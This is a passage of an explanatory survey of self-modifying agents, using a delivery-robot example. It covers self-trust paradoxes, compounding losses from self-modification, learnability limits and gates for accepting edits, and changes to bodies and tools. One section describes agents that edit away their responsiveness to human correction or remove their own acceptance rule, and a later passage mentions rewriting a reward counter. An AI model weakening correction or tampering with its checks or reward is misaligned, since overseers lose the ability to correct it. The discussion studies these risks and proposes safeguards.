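Giving the robot too much trust in its future versions can be worse than giving it too little. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares describe this problem, which they call the procrastination paradox, in *Problems of Self-Reference in Self-Improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2014). Suppose the robot must recharge at some point, and any day will do. Today's robot waits because it trusts tomorrow's robot to recharge, or to wait only after proving that a later robot will recharge. Tomorrow's robot reasons the same way. Each seems to have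 a proof that a later robot will recharge, but none ever does. A fix for too little trust therefore has to allow harmless rewrites without allowing this argument.

Other repairs replace proof with probability. In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues showed that a system can consistently assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, provided it knows them only to within an arbitrarily small margin of error. Their proof gives no way to compute such a system. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, gives a method that a computer could run in principle, though it is far too slow to use. The method gradually assigns sensible probabilities to mathematical statements and comes to trust its own future probabilities more than its present ones. This guarantee holds only in the long run, with no useful bound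 on how long that takes. It also concerns trust in future beliefs, whereas the robot needs to trust a successor's actions.

### Small errors in choosing a successor

An agent that relies on probabilities or estimates will sometimes choose an option slightly worse than the best one. In ordinary decisions this does limited damage, but Jakub Tětek, Marek Sklenka and Tomáš Gavenčiak showed in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) that the same imperfection may cause exponentially growing losses for an agent that can change itself.

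The cause is discounting. Suppose the delivery robot tolerates any choice whose value is within 0.1 of the best. It might choose a next policy that delivers for 44 steps and then stands still forever. At step 44, standing still forever will be worth 10 less than delivering, but discounted to today the loss is only 0.9⁴⁴ × 10, or about 0.097, so the robot accepts the policy. A robot that couldn't change itself would decide again at step 44. Standing still would lose it a full point in that step alone, so it would keep delivering. In general, a policy whose loss is ε when judged today can have a loss of ε/γᵗ when judged t steps later. With γ = 0.9, that later loss doubles about every seven steps.

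Everitt and colleagues' theorem about realistic agents doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that the first policy is exactly optimal. Tětek and colleagues also considered agents with slightly wrong goals, an inaccurate model of the environment or the wrong discount factor, and found that the harm from these imperfections does not grow over time. Such an agent solves a slightly wrong problem perfectly, so it has no reason to choose a successor that pursues anything else.

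### When a series of edits removes the guarantee of learning

*Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) examines when, for agents that change how they learn, good results on a test sample carry over to new cases. A later revision of the preprint, titled *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, corrects several of the results.

The analysis starts from PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, the standard theory of when learning from examples works. A learner uses randomly drawn examples to pick a rule from a family of possible rules. The family is learnable in the distribution-free sense if some number of examples, whatever distribution they come from, is enough to get close to the family's best rule with high probability. This holds exactly when the family has a finite VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension, which is the size of the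 largest set of cases that the family can label in every possible way. If a family can fit any labels, fitting the observed ones gives the learner no evidence about the rest.

Wang and colleagues divide the ways an agent can change into five axes.

| Axis | What the agent changes | How it affects learnability |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | update rule, learning rates, when to stop | cannot rescue a family with infinite VC dimension |
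| Representation | the family of rules it can learn | sets the VC dimension directly |
| Architecture | wiring, depth, width | acts through the family of rules |
| Substrate | the machine and its memory | none between equivalent computers, but too little memory can prevent learning |
| Metacognition | how it selects and approves changes | can keep the family within a limit |

The algorithm axis corresponds to the learning rule U. Representation and architecture determine which behaviour maps the parameters can express, and the substrate is part of the body. The preprint gives an example of how the substrate can limit learning. The rules "answer yes from k upwards", one for each whole number k, have a VC dimension of 1, so an ordinary computer can learn them. But a machine with eight bits of memory has only 256 possible states, so it cannot distinguish 300 values of k, however many examples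 it is given.

The agent in this model makes a change whenever it can prove that the change immediately raises its utility. Its reachable family is the set of rules it could come to use by following this policy. The main theorem is that self-modification preserves distribution-free learnability if and only if the reachable family has finite VC dimension. If the dimension is at most K, the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to K. If the dimension is infinite, no number of examples is enough for every possible source of data.

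An agent can lose this guarantee through edits that each look useful. Suppose the delivery robot tries to predict from the temperature whether the left corridor will be clear. It computes a polynomial in the temperature and predicts "clear" when the result is 0 or more. A polynomial of degree d can change sign at most d times and can be fitted to any d + 1 points, so the family has a VC dimension of d + 1. In fact, temperature makes no difference, and the corridor is clear on 80% of days. The robot has ten reports, two of them "blocked", from days with quite different temperatures.

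With degree 0, the best the robot can do is always predict "clear". An edit that allows degree 2 lets it mark off a small range of temperatures around one blocked day, and an edit that allows degree 4 lets it mark off a range around each of the two blocked days. Suppose each range covers a tenth of all days. Inside a range, the robot now predicts "blocked" and is wrong 80% of the time.

| Degree allowed | VC dimension | Error on the ten reports | True error |
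|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 3 | 10% | 26% |
| 4 | 5 | 0% | 32% |

Each edit is an improvement according to the robot's own records. At degree 4, the robot could still recover with more reports. If the unspecified constant in the formula is set to 1, coming within five percentage points of the family's best rule with 95% confidence takes about 1,600 reports at degree 0, 3,200 at degree 4, and 9,600 at degree 20. But if the robot raises the degree again whenever new reports contain exceptions, the reachable family includes polynomials of every degree, and no number of reports fixed in advance is enough.

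The first version of the theorem limited the VC dimension of each family that the agent passes through. The revision limits the VC dimension of all those families taken together. After each edit, the robot might keep one polynomial and discard the rest. A family with a single member has a VC dimension of 0, so every stage would meet the original condition, but the robot could still end up with a polynomial that fits the reports, whatever they are.

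### Two gates

Wang and colleagues propose a rule for accepting edits, which they call Two-Gate. The agent sets aside a validation set, a separate collection of examples for testing, and accepts an edit only if both conditions hold:

- Validation: the new error on the validation set is lower than the old one by at least 2ε + τ.
- Capacity: the new family lies inside a fixed family whose VC dimension is at most K.

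Here ε is a bound on how far any rule's measured error is likely to be from its true error, and τ (tau) is the improvement the agent requires. In the worst case, measurement understates the new rule's error by ε and overstates the old rule's by the same amount. So if the new rule's measured error is lower by 2ε + τ, its true error is lower by at least τ. The robot's polynomial edits would very probably fail the validation gate, because they make its predictions worse on fresh days.

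The rule also limits how many edits an agent can accept. If its error is 20%, the lowest possible error is 10% and τ is two percentage points, it can accept at most five edits, and it may stop sooner. In the first version of their paper, Wang and colleagues claimed that the agent ends up close to the best rule in the whole capped family. The revised proof compares the agent only with the best rule in the family it has reached, so the agent can get stuck with a poor family when no single edit improves it enough to be accepted.

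The margin is large because ε has to hold for every rule in the capped family at once. For a validation set of n examples and 95% confidence, ε is roughly the square root of (K + 3)/n, again with the constant set to 1. For K = 5 and 500 examples, ε is about 13 percentage points, so an edit has to improve the measured error by more than 25 points. With 10,000 examples, the required improvement is nearly six points. The suggested capacity estimate for a neural network is larger than its number of parameters, so a model with 27 billion weights would need tens of billions of validation examples before the bound became useful. Fan and colleagues' model gained 6.6 points from an edit to its own weights, but that edit could never have passed. Testing each edit on fresh examples would allow a much smaller margin, because the agent would have to estimate only two error rates.

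The earlier version reports a small experiment in which one agent kept expanding its family of rules and another used the two gates. The first ended with a test loss of 0.409 and the second with 0.350. Wang and colleagues call the difference a 17% relative improvement, although it is about 14% of the higher loss. The result agrees with the theory, but one would also expect it from ordinary overfitting, in which a model fits chance patterns in its data.

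The theory also requires all examples to be independent draws from one unchanging source, but an agent's actions usually affect what it sees next. For example, a robot that receives reports only on the corridor it used doesn't meet this condition. The proofs treat one axis at a time, but Wang and colleagues point out that combining a small change of architecture with a new representation can multiply capacity, so separate limits for each axis aren't enough.

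An agent might not make such edits at all. The theorems that predict runaway growth assume a utility function that rewards capacity itself and an agent that considers only immediate utility. A realistic agent that valued its later performance would count the damage to its learning against the edit, if it could foresee that damage. An agent that loses the guarantee may also still learn well, as large neural networks often do well on new cases even though the theory gives no useful guarantee for them. Wang and colleagues reply that the risk builds up over hundreds of edits, which is plausible, but their small experiment doesn't establish it.

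### Testing changes to an agent's program

Agents that rewrite the program around a fixed language model need a test that doesn't depend on VC dimension. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, provide one ("harness" is another word for scaffold). Such agents usually look for edits that fix their failures, and the danger is that an edit breaks something that used to work. Let Z be the share of tasks that the agent now fails, L the contribution of the failed tasks to the change in its average score, and D the average change, up or down, on the tasks it now gets right. Then

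overall gain ≥ L − (1 − Z) × D,

because in the worst case every change on the second group is a loss.

Suppose an agent fails 40% of its tasks and an edit fixes a quarter of those failures, a gain of L = 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10 in its overall success rate. If its chance of success on the other tasks shifts by 0.1 on average, the largest possible loss is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, so the edit raises the overall rate by at least 0.04. If the average shift is 0.2, the loss could be as large as 0.12, and the edit may lower the overall rate.

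The validation rule requires a minimum L and a maximum D, with allowances for measurement error. Cai and colleagues call it Two-Gate too, though it has no capacity gate. With high probability, the guaranteed gains from successive edits add up, even though each edit depends on the ones before it. The agent has to collect new reference data each time it adopts an edit, because the edit changes how it fails.

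Once an agent is good enough, the rule can't approve any further edits. Suppose the rule allows an average change of 0.05 on tasks that now succeed, measurement error adds another 0.02, and each task scores 1 or 0. Once the agent solves about 93.3% of its tasks, even an edit that fixed every remaining failure would gain too little to outweigh these two allowances. Cai and colleagues get past this ceiling with a second rule that subtracts each edit's measured losses instead of the maximum allowed. But testing still takes more trial runs as the agent improves. If the agent's average score is u below the maximum, the number of runs needed to tell a small gain from a small loss grows, in the worst case, at least in proportion to 1/u.

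Cai and colleagues tried their framework on DS-1000, a set of data-science programming problems. A language model proposed 288 edits to its solving program, and only two passed validation on 48 tasks. When they retested the valid proposals on other tasks, with three fresh runs per task, about a third of the 288 met the target. For one rejected edit, further analysis supported an overall gain of at least 5.6 percentage points on those tasks. Its estimated L in validation was 0.146, but it was rejected because, with so few tasks, the lower bound was 0.038, short of the required 0.05.

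The one-third figure is less encouraging than it looks, because many of the edits that met the target may have made the agent no better. The target required L to be at least 0.05 and allowed D to be as high as 0.50. By Cai and colleagues' own inequality, meeting it guarantees an improvement only for an agent that fails more than 90% of its tasks.

### Changes that weaken later correction

Cai and colleagues also construct a case in which a first edit succeeds and leaves the agent unable to produce any further edits that qualify. A test of present performance would approve that edit. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, argue that the same can happen to an agent's ability to take correction from people. They call an agent teachable if, after any changes it is allowed to make, it can still absorb new information such as corrective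 feedback and revised goals. (They again describe the agent by five axes, but memory and the reward interface replace architecture and substrate.)

Their simplest example is a learner that responds to both task rewards and human corrections but gradually reduces the weight it gives to corrections. Suppose each edit halves that weight. After ten edits, a correction has 1/1,024 of its original effect, so a lesson that once took five corrections now takes 5,120. The agent still does its tasks as well as before, still runs its update procedure and may never refuse an instruction. Unlike the realistic agent, which resists a new goal, this learner receives the correction, but its behavior barely changes.

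Wang and colleagues hypothesize that agents may have an incentive to become less teachable, because corrections can reduce the utility they are pursuing. Agents may also become less teachable without this incentive. If a system selects edits by task scores alone, it doesn't penalize edits that weaken the agent's response to correction, just as SEAL's reward didn't penalize forgetting what the model had learned from earlier passages.

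Their experiment provides little support either way. It compares a classifier whose training stops at a fixed budget with one whose training continues to 2.4 times that budget. Accuracy on familiar data is almost the same, at 91.7% and 91.5%. After the same batch of corrections, accuracy on held-out correction data rises by 0.0050 for the first and 0.0044 for the second. The reported spread of each gain is more than 0.003, several times the difference between the two gains, though Wang and colleagues emphasize that the differences point in a consistent direction. The experiment also doesn't test self-modification, because the experimenters, not the classifier, extend the training.

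The proposed test is useful even if the incentive turns out to be weak. Before an edit is accepted, the edited version receives a fixed batch of corrections, and the test measures how much its behaviour changes, including on cases outside the batch. If its behaviour changes by less than a set minimum, the edit is rejected.

An agent that can edit its own acceptance rule can remove it, whatever test the rule applies. Wang and colleagues suggest either keeping the rule where the agent cannot edit it, for example in hardware or with an outside approver, or requiring every edit to the rule to preserve the limits it enforces. The second option leaves the agent more freedom, but the agent must then show that the new rule will still reject what the old one would have rejected. This may be easy to check for a fixed cap on capacity. If the rule accepts edits based on proofs, however, the agent again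 needs the kind of trust that Löb's theorem restricts.

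## Changing the body

Faster wheels change what the delivery robot's outputs do in the world, and a new camera changes the input that the same corridor produces. Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay (2014), in *A Theory of Cheap Control in Embodied Systems*, define a body by these two effects. Each is a channel, which amounts to a table of probabilities:

β(w; s) = the probability that the sensors report s when the world is in state w

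α(w, a; w′) = the probability that the world moves from w to w′ when the actuators receive output a

Between the channels is the agent's own rule, π(s; a), the probability of output a after reading s. It uses only the present reading, so it is a current behaviour map, although Montúfar and colleagues call it a policy. The probability that the world goes from w to w′ in one step is then

the sum, over all s and a, of β(w; s) × π(s; a) × α(w, a; w′).

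Suppose the camera detects a blocked corridor 90% of the time, the robot tries to turn round whenever the camera detects a blockage and at no other time, and the motors carry out a turn 95% of the time. The probability that the robot turns round at a blocked corridor is then 0.9 × 1 × 0.95 = 0.855.

Motor strength, weight and leg length affect α, because they determine how far a given output moves the robot. Sensor quality and position affect β. Shape usually affects both, since a taller robot sees over boxes but tips over more easily. The body's present condition, such as the angle of a knee or the charge of a battery, is part of w, because Montúfar and colleagues count the body as part of the world. The processor limits which rules π the robot can run and how quickly, but it appears in neither channel. A robot with a slow processor may therefore produce the right output too late.

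### Cheap control

An agent's body determines which differences between policies have any effect. Suppose exactly one of the two corridors is clear each morning. A working camera would report "light" when the left corridor is clear and "dark" when the right one is. The robot's camera is faulty and reports "light" or "dark" with equal probability, whichever corridor is clear.

| Rule | Finds the clear corridor with the faulty camera | With the working camera |
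|---|---|---|
| Left on "light", right on "dark" | 50% | 100% |
| Right on "light", left on "dark" | 50% | 0% |
| Toss a coin every time | 50% | 50% |

With the faulty camera, the robot goes left half the time under all three rules, so someone who watched only its movements could not tell the rules apart. Two numbers specify π, the probability of going left on "light" and the probability of going left on "dark", but with this camera only their average affects what the robot does.

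Montúfar and colleagues call the number of independent ways in which behaviour can vary the embodied behaviour dimension, d, and show that

d ≤ rank(β) × rank(α).

The rank of β is the number of patterns of readings that the world can produce, leaving out any pattern that is a weighted combination of others. The rank of α is likewise the number of independent differences the outputs can make. The faulty camera has one pattern and the two outputs can differ in one way, so d is at most 1 × 1 = 1. For the working camera the limit is 2 × 1 = 2. When d is small, a controller needs only one rule from each group of equivalent rules, so it can be much simpler than one that can represent them all. This is what "cheap control" means. An extreme example is Tad McGeer's Passive Dynamic Walker of 1990, a pair of mechanical legs that walks down a slope with no controller.

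Montúfar and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated six-legged robot with 12 joints. Each joint has a sensor and an actuator with 16 levels, so there are 16¹², or about 280 trillion, possible combinations of readings. A conditional restricted Boltzmann machine, the type of network they used, would need at least 8 × 10²⁶ hidden units to imitate every possible rule. But in recordings of one walking gait, 63 combinations made up 80% of the data, and the estimated d was 3. According to their theorem, 63 + 3 − 1 = 65 hidden units are then enough.

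Montúfar and colleagues trained 100 networks of each size from 1 to 100 hidden units, ran each network ten times for 30 seconds, and recorded the greatest distance for each size. The best networks came close to the original gait's 20.6 metres at about 65 units, so the theorem does not seem to overestimate the required size by much. The 80% cutoff was a judgement call, though they made it before seeing the results. The figure of 65 also applies to one gait, not to everything the legs can do.

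Under this theory, an agent can improve its body and still perform worse at first. While the camera is faulty, nothing in the robot's experience favours "left on light" over "right on light", so it may have settled on either. If it then repairs the camera, its success rate might rise to 100% or fall to zero. The best available rule now works better than before the repair, but the robot may have to learn that rule first.

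### Sensitivity and mortality

Montúfar and colleagues assume that an agent can change its policy π but not its channels. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, drop this assumption and ask which states of the world can change the agent. They call an agent sensitive to a state if that state alters how its sensors, policy or actuators work. By this definition, a simulated agent that learns from rewards is somewhat embodied, because events in the simulation change its parameters. But those events usually can't change its senses, its basic actions or its method of selecting a policy. Some simulated agents could be more sensitive, such as ones that had to collect a resource to keep their eyesight sharp, or that could grow and lose limbs. Living organisms are the extreme case, since physical events can alter any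 part of them.

Sensitivity gives an agent an indirect way to modify itself. If dust blurs the delivery robot's camera, driving through a dusty basement changes β, and wiping the lens changes it back. (One could instead keep β fixed and record the dust in w, a choice that affects whether a new body counts as a new problem.)

The limiting case is death. Christov-Moore and colleagues define a terminal state as one in which the agent's sensors, policy and actuators no longer function, and model it as a state that the agent stays in whatever it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, software resets the agent after such a state and a new episode begins, but a mortal agent is not reset. In terms of the channels, every output has the same effect, so d is 0 and differences between policies no longer matter. Many changes are irreversible to a lesser degree, which Christov-Moore and colleagues measure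 by the time and energy needed to undo them. Restoring a smashed glass jar, for example, takes far more of both than putting its lid back on.

Mortality changes what a new body is worth. Suppose faster wheels would let the delivery robot earn 1.5 per step instead of 1, but with a 5% risk at every step of falling down the stairs and breaking for good. Its value V would satisfy

V = 1.5 + 0.9 × 0.95 × V,

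which gives V = 1.5/(1 − 0.855), or about 10.3. That is slightly better than the 10 it gets with its old wheels. With a 10% risk, the value falls to 1.5/(1 − 0.81), or about 7.9, and the robot should keep the old wheels. The chance of survival multiplies the discount factor, so a risky body makes later rewards count for less.

### When the body changes

Research on changeable bodies covers three easily confused situations. A designer or search program may set the body before the agent acts, the agent may choose its body at the start of its task, or the agent may change its body during the task.

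The timing of a change can matter a great deal. Suppose the delivery robot can have wheels or legs, and every route has ten stretches. Wheels take 1 minute on a flat stretch and 10 minutes on a flight of stairs, while legs take 3 minutes on either. The route is entirely flat on half of all days, and on the rest it has five flat stretches followed by five flights of stairs. Switching from wheels to legs partway through a route takes 2 minutes.

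| Who sets the body, and when | Flat route | Route with stairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A designer, once for all days | 30 minutes (legs) | 30 minutes (legs) | 30 minutes |
| The robot, every morning | 10 minutes (wheels) | 30 minutes (legs) | 20 minutes |
| The robot, on the way | 10 minutes (wheels) | 22 minutes (both) | 16 minutes |

The designer picks legs because wheels would be slower, averaging 32.5 minutes. A robot that chooses between legs and wheels each morning does better, but only if it knows the day's route. Switching during the trip is best here, but it would lose its advantage over the morning choice if a switch took more than 10 minutes.

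### A body designed in advance

In *Reinforcement Learning for Improving Agent Design*, Ha (2018) optimized a network's weights and a simulated body's measurements together, as a single list of numbers. In each round, the method drew 192 lists at random around its current guess, tested each in 16 runs, and moved the guess towards the lists that earned more reward. The body stayed the same throughout each run.

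One test used the Ant, a standard simulated four-legged robot. The search could change each of 36 leg measurements by up to 75%, and it produced legs that were mostly longer and thinner. The average score rose from 3,447 with the standard body to 5,789 with the learned one. On an obstacle course for a two-legged walker, the final scores were closer, at 335 for the learned body and 313 for the standard one. But on a 96-core machine, the search solved the course in 12 hours when it could change the body, compared with 40 hours when it could not, so a better body can also make a good policy easier to find. These figures come from single representative runs, but learned bodies also scored consistently higher across ten repeats.

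Ha then rewarded the walker for having small legs. With 8% of the original leg area, it scored 323 on an easier course, above the 300 needed to solve the task. On the obstacle course, it needed 27%.

An outer search can also optimize directly for simple control. *Optimization and control of actuator networks in variable geometry truss systems* (2025) uses a genetic algorithm, which improves designs by variation and selection, to design robots built from bars so that a simple control system can produce several complex motions.

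In Ha's work, a search sets the body's measurements before the agent takes its first action. Ha describes this as the agent learning to modify its own body, but neither this nor DiscoRL's search for a learning rule is self-modification.

### A body chosen at the start of the task

*Transform2Act* (Yuan, Song and colleagues, 2021) makes designing the body part of the agent's task. Every episode begins with a simple skeleton. For a fixed number of steps, the agent can attach a new joint to each existing joint, delete the existing joint if no other joint hangs from it, or leave it unchanged. In the next few steps, the agent adjusts the length and size of its bones and the strength of its motors. It then starts to move. The design steps earn no reward, so the agent has to learn what a design is worth from the rewards it collects later.

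Yuan and colleagues expanded the state to include the current design and stage. The part of the policy that controls movement takes the design as input, so one network can control many bodies, and what it learns with one body can help with another. In older evolutionary methods, agents with different bodies mostly learned separately.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on four simulated movement tasks, with six runs each, and report that it beat three earlier methods by an order of magnitude in learning speed and final performance. The resulting bodies included a giraffe-like runner, a spider-like body with long legs, and a squid-like swimmer.

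In this set-up, the agent's own actions build its body. But the design part of the policy receives no information about the surroundings, and after training it always takes its most probable action, so it builds the same body every time from the same starting skeleton. A delivery robot built this way could not choose wheels for flat routes and legs for routes with stairs. The result is close to a body designed in advance, although the agent learns the design by a different method.

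Yuan and colleagues kept the design stage separate because adding or removing a joint in the middle of a task would break the laws of physics, and an agent might exploit that. For example, a robot that could instantly grow a two-metre leg could cross a gap without learning to jump.

### A body changed during the task

*DittoGym* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives simulated soft robots a physically plausible way to reshape themselves while they work. It models the robots in two dimensions as thousands of particles. At each step, the policy outputs a grid of forces that pull on the particles like muscles. The body springs back from a small stress, but a stress above a threshold deforms it permanently. An action can therefore move the body or reshape it, depending on how strong the forces are, and the body's current shape is part of the state.

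In one of DittoGym's eight tasks, a round robot has to get into a box through a narrow slot and push the lid off from inside. The trained robot flattens itself, grows two very short legs to run through the slot, then absorbs the legs and grows a tall torso to lift the lid. Huang and colleagues say in their introduction that four of the tasks need more than one change of shape, but they mark three in their list of tasks.

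The main difficulty is exploration. Each action consists of 512 numbers, two for each point on the full 16 × 16 grid. Random values at that resolution pull neighbouring particles in different directions, so the body hardly changes. Huang and colleagues therefore first trained a policy on an 8 × 8 grid, which moves large chunks of the body together, and then trained a second network to refine its output. Over three runs per task, this method learned faster than the alternatives, and only its policies succeeded at the long, multi-stage tasks.

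A DittoGym robot cannot damage its policy by deforming itself, because the policy runs outside the simulated body. In the terms of Christov-Moore and colleagues, the robot's shape is sensitive to what it does, but the network that controls the shape is not. The real robot that inspired the simulation, a magnetic slime from 2022, is also controlled from outside its body, by a magnetic field.

*Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024; later published in Science Advances) describes physical robots that grow by adding parts. The basic part is a motorised bar that can extend from 28 to 43 centimetres and has magnets at both ends. On its own, a bar can only crawl forwards and backwards. In the main demonstration, six bars formed a triangle and a three-pointed star, which joined into a flat diamond with a tail. This shape crawled off a ledge and folded itself against an obstacle into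 a tetrahedron, a pyramid with a triangular base. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick.

On a ten-degree downward slope, the walking stick made the tetrahedron 66.5% faster. The gain came entirely from quicker steps, which took 16 seconds instead of 36 but covered about 0.20 body lengths instead of 0.27. The new gait was also much less regular, and the robot tended to turn off course.

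Wyder and colleagues also had a robot replace a part. When a bar's battery runs low, its program makes it contract fully and let go. In a staged replacement, the tetrahedron attached itself to a spare bar, dropped its walking stick, toppled over twice to get into position, and then picked up the spare. In another experiment, a finished robot lifted a flat group of bars from above so that they could form a new tetrahedron. This worked in three of ten attempts with the final set-up.

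In every physical experiment, a person controlled the bars from a keyboard, sometimes by starting a prepared sequence of movements, so the robots changed their bodies with their own motors but did not decide to do so. To find out how often the shapes form by chance, Wyder and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs of 20 minutes with random commands. The diamond with a tail appeared in 44.3% of runs and the tetrahedron in none. They conclude that, given enough time, the bars could "grow" on their own even if they acted at random. That may be true, but the results suggest that the tetrahedron forms in fewer than about 0.15% of runs, and people had adjusted the surroundings to make folding easier.

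The word "metabolism" also needs some care, because Wyder and colleagues require a robot to grow without outside machinery but allow it a supply of energy and ready-made parts. *Self-Concern Across Scales* (2022) distinguishes between machines that assemble supplied materials and organisms, which continuously make their own parts. The robots built from bars are machines of this kind. They do go beyond the growing robots that *Toward Growing Robots* (2018) reviewed, none of which used anything from their surroundings. *Tip-Growing Robots* (Al Harthy, Sadati and colleagues, 2025) reviews another kind of robot, which extends its body at one end by turning it inside out or depositing new material. These robots move by growing, which lets them reach places that are hard to get into.

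### Relearning the body after damage

An agent that plans its movements needs to know what each output will do. When its body changes, this knowledge and its predictions about any further change go out of date. *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (Bongard, Zykov and Lipson, 2006) describes a walking robot that works out the structure of its own body and does so again after damage.

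The Future of Things' *Self Modeling Robot* describes a robot that makes a random movement and records how far its body tilts in two directions. It then forms several models of itself that could explain the result. It looks for the movement for which the models' predictions differ most, carries it out, and uses the new measurements to revise the models. After several rounds, it picks the best model and uses it to find a way of walking.

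Suppose the delivery robot pulls to the left after a fall, and it has two models of the damage. In one, the left wheel is worn and covers 20% less ground per turn in either direction. In the other, the left motor has become weak, but only when driving forward. Driving forward again would not help the robot choose between them, because both models predict a pull to the left. Reversing briefly would help, because the robot should veer only if the wheel is worn. If it is, the robot can compensate by turning that wheel 25% faster (0.8 × 1.25 = 1).

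According to Scientific American, earlier robots would have tried hundreds of thousands of movements or more to recover from damage. Bongard told the magazine that a planetary rover can't be expected to do that, because it might damage itself further or fall off a cliff. The self-model lets the robot try most movements in simulation, where a bad one can't damage it. It still needs real movements to find out which simulation is right.

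Some robots can recover from damage without a model of themselves. In *Adaptive and Resilient Soft Tensegrity Robots*, researchers removed a spring from a robot made of struts and springs and had it learn a new gait by trial and error. It succeeded within 30 trials, but its median speed was 6.5 centimetres per second, compared with 11.5 for the intact robot. In *A brittle star-like robot capable of immediately adapting to unexpected physical damage*, Kano, Sato and colleagues (2017) avoided the delay of relearning by using decentralised control modelled on the brittle star, which can lose several arms and still escape from predators.

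A robot can also use its self-model to compare bodies it doesn't have yet. A controller that copes with a missing arm doesn't let the robot predict whether an extra arm would be useful. A robot with an accurate simulation of its present body could add a simulated arm and test it, although the 2006 procedure doesn't make such predictions.

### Tools and permissions

The two channels also apply to a software agent. Its β includes the files it can read, the searches it can run and how much text it can take in at once. Its α includes the commands that other programs will carry out for it. Suppose the program that schedules the parcels can read the building's booking system but not change it. If it outputs "cancel booking 12", nothing happens. Giving it permission to edit bookings changes α, so the same output then cancels the booking.

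The same three situations apply to tools. A developer may fix the tools in advance, the agent may choose from the available tools before it starts, or it may write new ones as it works, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents did when they improved their own editing tool.

The result about equivalent policies matters for testing. Two scheduling programs might differ only in when they output "cancel". As long as neither has permission to edit bookings, they have the same effect on the bookings, so a test of the bookings alone cannot tell them apart. Once both get permission, one may start cancelling bookings that the other would leave alone. To predict this, a tester has to examine the programs' outputs, including those the system blocks, or grant the permission in a realistic copy of the system.

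A program's tools and permissions differ from a body in several ways. A robot has to carry the weight of a new arm, and only one robot can use the arm at a time, whereas a thousand copies of a program can share one tool. Physical law limits what an arm can lift, but a permission depends on another program to enforce it, and people can change that program, or it may contain a mistake. An administrator can also restore a deleted permission exactly, while a repaired leg is seldom quite the same as before.

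Death is less clear-cut for software as well. A stopped program can do nothing, and Christov-Moore and colleagues would call that state terminal from the agent's own perspective, even if someone else could restart it. But its weights may survive undamaged on a disk, and a restart can restore the state it was in just before it stopped.

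## Where the agent ends and the environment begins

Montúfar and colleagues count a robot's body as part of the world, while Christov-Moore and colleagues treat its sensors and actuators as parts of the agent that the world can alter. If the delivery robot swaps its wheels for legs, it changes its surroundings on the first view and itself on the second. The two groups disagree about the boundary, meaning which parts of a system belong to the agent and which belong to its environment.

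Sutton and Barto count anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. A robot can send its motors any voltage at any moment, but the speed of its wheels also depends on the battery, the load and the floor. The voltage is the agent's action, so the motors and wheels are part of the environment, as are a person's muscles and skeleton. The boundary depends on what the agent fully controls, not on what it knows, just as someone may know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it.

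The rule allows several boundaries in one machine. If the delivery robot's route planner outputs "third floor", that output is the planner's action and part of the state for the program that drives the motors. Sutton and Barto ask whether a driver's actions are movements of the pedals, forces at the tyres, twitches of the muscles or choices of where to go, and whether there is a fundamental reason to prefer one answer. They write that, in practice, choosing the states, actions and rewards determines the boundary.

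### An agent that can rebuild its body

A robot with access to a workshop can change its body, but whether that makes the body part of the agent under the rule depends on what "arbitrarily" means.

On a weak reading, an agent can change something arbitrarily if its actions can eventually put it in any condition. A robot's body then counts as part of the agent, but so does every parcel the robot can carry to any room, and the environment would shrink as the agent became more capable.

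On a strong reading, something is part of the agent only if the agent's choice alone determines it within one step, whatever state the world is in. The body is then usually part of the environment. Suppose a robot can swap its wheels for legs, but the swap takes two minutes, needs a spare set of legs and may fail. The robot can always choose to start a swap, so starting it is an action. The legs are a consequence of that action, just as a delivered parcel would be.

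Even the strong reading depends on the length of a step, which Sutton and Barto allow to be any stage of decision-making. If a step is a whole day and the swap always works before the robot sets out, choosing legs is as much an action as choosing the left corridor. If a step is a minute, the robot is halfway through a swap at some steps, and its body is part of the state. Gupta suggests in *The Agent-Environment Boundary* that the distinction between actions and observations can shift as an agent's control and understanding grow. For example, a robot that could at first only observe what it stands on may later be able to choose it.

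Treating a body that the agent doesn't fully control as part of the agent leads to wrong predictions. In the earlier example, a route with stairs took 30 minutes on legs and 55 on wheels. If the body counts as part of the robot's choice, the predicted time for choosing legs is 30 minutes. But if the swap to legs jams one time in five and leaves the robot on wheels, the average is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 55 = 35 minutes. Treating the body as part of the environment lets the description include the chance of a jam.

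But the strong reading would leave almost nothing of the agent. The delivery robot can't set its own parameter θ to any value it likes, because its learning rule computes θ from an evening report that the robot doesn't control, so θ and the learning rule would both belong to the environment. The criterion works only if it applies to signals rather than parts. A signal is an action if the agent's choice alone determines it, and whatever computes that choice belongs to the agent, even if the agent can't change it. The robot's parameters and processor are then part of the agent, while its legs are part of the environment, however often the robot replaces them.

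Reward is a harder case. Sutton and Barto always place the calculation of reward outside the agent because it defines the task and so must be beyond the agent's arbitrary control. But if a chip counts the robot's deliveries and the robot's gripper can rewrite that chip in one step, then by the general rule the robot controls the count completely. The hardware fails to meet Sutton and Barto's requirement, and the count no longer defines a task.

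### One system, two guarantees

Moving the boundary can change what a theory guarantees about an agent even when the agent stays the same. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) starts from the common practice of shrinking Atari screen images before passing them to a neural network. One can count the shrinking as part of the environment or as part of the agent. Many quantities in the theory depend on this choice, even though the software is the same either way.

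His smallest example is a contextual bandit, a decision problem that lasts a single step. The agent observes a context, acts and receives a reward. In a version for the delivery robot, the robot starts each morning by photographing a notice that reads A or B with equal probability. Its only action earns 1 on A days and 0 on B days. Shrinking the photograph turns both notices into the same grey patch, so the only prediction the robot can represent is a reward of 0.5 every day.

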